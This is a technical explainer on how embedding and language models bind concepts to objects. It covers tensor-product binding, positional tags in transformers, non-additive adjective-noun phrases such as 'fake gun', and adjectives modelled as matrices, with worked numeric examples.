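Embedding models can learn a better rule than addition. When the researchers trained pairs of transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, the models learned to bind concepts in objects they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half of them for this to happen. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. The researchers also tried to reproduce the models' embeddings with simple formulas. Sums of concept vectors recovered the concepts but not the objects. Adding a term that multiplied concept vectors entry by entry recovered both.

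### Tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses products for binding. It describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In our scene, the roles could be "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere", with red and blue as fillers. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply each entry of f by each entry of r. The resulting products form the tensor product f ⊗ r, and the representation of the whole structure is the sum of the tensor products for its roles.

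Suppose red is (2, 1) and blue is (1, 3), while the cube role is (1, 0) and the sphere role is (0.6, 0.8).

| Entry of filler × entry of role | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| First × first | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 |
| First × second | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |
| Second × first | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 |
| Second × second | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

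The two scenes now differ, and a linear map can still read each filler. To read the cube's colour, we can reuse (1, −0.75) from the two-atom steering example, because its inner product is 1 with the cube role and 0 with the sphere role. The linear map then has the rows (1, −0.75, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −0.75). For the first scene, these rows give 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, which is red. For the second, they give 1 and 3, which is blue. In this reference's terms, "colour of the cube" is a concept with two rows.

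Smolensky proves that this method is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If we instead read with the cube's own role vector, we get (2.6, 2.8), which is red plus 0.6 times blue. When role vectors have length 1, as here, this shortcut multiplies the wrong filler by the cosine of the angle between the two roles, so it is exact only when the roles are at right angles.

Tensor products even satisfy additive decomposition if we choose the attributes well. If "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere" are separate attributes, the scene is a sum of one vector for each, but "red" has a different vector for the cube than for the sphere. So the failure of a bag of concepts rules out only an additive decomposition in which all objects share the same value vectors.

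The roles must distinguish the objects. If we used only "colour" and "shape" as roles, red and blue would both fill the colour role, cube and sphere would both fill the shape role, and the two scenes would again have equal sums. Smolensky describes the same problem for pairs of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", "ab" together with "cd" has the same representation as "ad" together with "cb". Using the role "followed by b" instead solves the problem.

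A tensor product needs many dimensions because its length is the filler's length times the role's length. Reading the fillers exactly requires role vectors at least as long as the number of roles in use. Ten roles with fillers of 100 entries therefore need 1,000 dimensions, and splitting each role into ten raises the total to 10,000. With fewer dimensions, reading one filler also picks up parts of others, and the errors grow gradually as the structure gets larger. The entry-by-entry products in Uselis and colleagues' formula need fewer dimensions because they keep only the products of matching entries.

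Circular convolution, another compressed version of the tensor product, adds up groups of products so that the result has only as many entries as each original vector. Lewis and colleagues used it to build captions from roles and fillers, and scored 20% on the two-object test, which is chance. But they trained only the caption side and matched it to CLIP's existing image embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about what tensor products could do in a model that used them throughout.

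### Binding with tags

Language models keep a separate vector for each word or word fragment, so they don't have to fit a scene into one vector. Suppose a text says that Box Z contains coffee and Box M contains a stone. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds one tag to the vectors for "Box Z" and "coffee" and another to the vectors for "Box M" and "stone". When they switched the tags on the two contents and changed nothing else, models systematically attributed the contents to the wrong box, whereas adding random vectors had no effect. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) locates much of this information in a subspace that encodes the order in which boxes and contents appear, so the tags may be something like "first" and "second".

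Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found similar tags in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each tag is an object's position in the picture. The model had to complete a caption by describing the one object that the text had not yet mentioned. Around layers 18 to 21, it computed that object's position. From about layer 21 to 27, it used the position to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the matching image patches.

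To test the role of position, the researchers showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They computed the average difference between the vectors that attention uses to find two positions, then added it at one object and subtracted it at the other. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model answer with the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. Position tags therefore behave like steering directions, because one fixed vector changes an object's tagged position whatever the object looks like.

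Weak tags also account for some of the model's mistakes. In a three-by-three grid, accuracy was 99% when all the objects differed in colour and shape, and 89% when they shared features. In a four-by-four grid, the figures were 79% and 59%. Assouel and colleagues found weaker position information in the images with shared features. When they replaced it with the average from images whose objects all differed, accuracy rose to 94% in the smaller grid and 70% in the larger one, closing about half of each gap. The other half needs a different explanation, and the study covers only one model.

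Tags are consistent with additive decomposition, since each vector is roughly its content plus its tag. But the binding is preserved only while the vectors stay separate. If t₁ and t₂ are the tags, adding up red + t₁, cube + t₁, blue + t₂ and sphere + t₂ gives the same total as the scene with the colours swapped. The model avoids this because its attention heads compare tags and pick out the vectors that match, which is a nonlinear step. Binding by tags isn't evidence against additivity or linear readability in the individual vectors, but a probe on one vector, or on the average of all of them, can miss a binding that the model handles well.

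### Phrases that are not the sum of their words

Even with one object, a word may contribute something different in each phrase. When Trager and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", "house" changed the meaning of "green" in the pictures. They then computed value vectors from all the combinations of five colours and four objects. Images generated from the sum of the mean, "green" and "house" showed houses that were green in colour. Averaging had removed the phrase's special meaning, which was in the difference between its embedding and the sum. The evidence is a handful of images, but it counts against exact additivity in the text encoder. It doesn't count against linear readability, since a suitable direction could still separate greenhouses from green houses.

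"Hot dog" is a more extreme case. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models draw the right inferences from phrases. A red car is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle, but an alleged thief may not be a thief, and a compound like "hot dog" doesn't name a kind of dog. Replacing "cold" with "hot" turns a dog into a sausage but leaves soup as soup, so adding the same vector can't produce both changes. A model can store "hot dog" as a unit with its own vector, and an atom for food can still read the correct value from that vector, so only additivity fails.

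Adding directions could capture "small elephant", even though a small elephant is far bigger than a big mouse, if the model represents size on a logarithmic scale. Suppose "small" means two-thirds of the usual height. It then takes a metre off a three-metre elephant and a centimetre off a three-centimetre mouse, so heights in metres are not additive. The logarithms of the heights are additive, because both fall by the same amount. One atom could represent the animal's actual size on this scale, and another could represent whether it is small for its kind, so "small elephant" need not count against either property.

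Models can still get such phrases wrong for other reasons. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) describes models that learned to judge the size of shapes from examples in which only circles and rectangles were "big" and only squares and triangles were "small". When asked about a "small" circle, they answered yes if the circle was large, as if the word were still "big". They had learned one rule per noun, which was almost inevitable because the noun always determined the adjective in the training data. This is the problem of atoms that always occur together, and it isn't evidence about whether a representation could be additive or readable.

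In "fake gun", the adjective cancels part of the noun's meaning. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) points out that fake guns aren't the intersection of fake things and guns, and that most earlier work on combining word vectors leaves such adjectives out. An atom for "can fire" has valuation 1 for real guns and 0 for fake guns, real flowers and fake flowers. Changing "real" to "fake" lowers the valuation by 1 for guns but doesn't change it for flowers, so a representation with this atom can't be additive.

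A probe with a threshold could still identify the things that fire in an additive representation. It could add 1 for "gun" and subtract 1 for "fake". Real guns would score 1, fake guns and real flowers 0, and fake flowers −1, so a threshold of ½ would pick out only the real guns. "Fake gun" therefore rules out additivity if the model has an exact atom for firing, but not if it only needs to classify correctly.

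Sums also ignore how words group together, so "small (blue car)" and "blue (small car)" get the same vector even though they can describe different cars. In a car park where the blue cars are four to six metres long and all the others are three, a four-metre car is a small (blue car), because it is small for a blue car, but not a blue (small car), because it isn't small for a car.

### Adjectives as matrices

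Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, used matrix multiplication instead of addition. They represented each noun as a vector n and each adjective as a matrix B, and multiplied the two to get the phrase's vector, Bn. The change an adjective makes can then depend on the noun. They estimated the matrices from text, and their method reconstructed the vectors of unseen adjective-noun phrases significantly better than rival methods.

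Matrices can also represent grouping, because the result depends on the order in which we apply them. Suppose three entries record whether something looks like a gun, whether it fires and whether it is old, so that "gun" is (1, 1, 0). Let "old" add the first entry to the third, and let "fake" keep the first entry and set the other two to zero, since a newly made fake doesn't fire and isn't old. Both operations are linear. A fake old gun starts as an old gun, (1, 1, 1), and becomes (1, 0, 0), a new object that imitates an old one. An old fake gun starts as a fake gun, (1, 0, 0), and becomes (1, 0, 1), an imitation that has aged.

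If every noun vector includes an entry that is always 1, a matrix can also add a fixed vector, so addition is a special case of matrix multiplication. But in a 768-dimensional space, an adjective needs 768 numbers as a vector and 589,824 as a matrix. *Semantic Composition and Decomposition* (2014) notes that a test with 620 adjective-noun phrases would require at least 411 matrices, one for each adjective, and that the method cannot handle an adjective it was not trained on.

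In Lewis and colleagues' experiment with single objects, captions built with adjective matrices labelled 99.98% of the training images correctly, but only 0.9% of the images with new combinations. Captions built by adding an adjective vector to a noun vector scored 99.8% and 85%. Each colour appeared with fewer than two shapes on average, and learning a matrix from "red cube" and "red sphere" leaves its effect on "cylinder" unconstrained. An additive model must add the same "red" vector to every noun, and this restriction is an advantage when a combination really is close to a sum.

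In either case the phrase is a vector, so atoms apply to it as usual. The matrix changes how the parts combine, so it affects additive decomposition but not the definition of a concept as a linear map.
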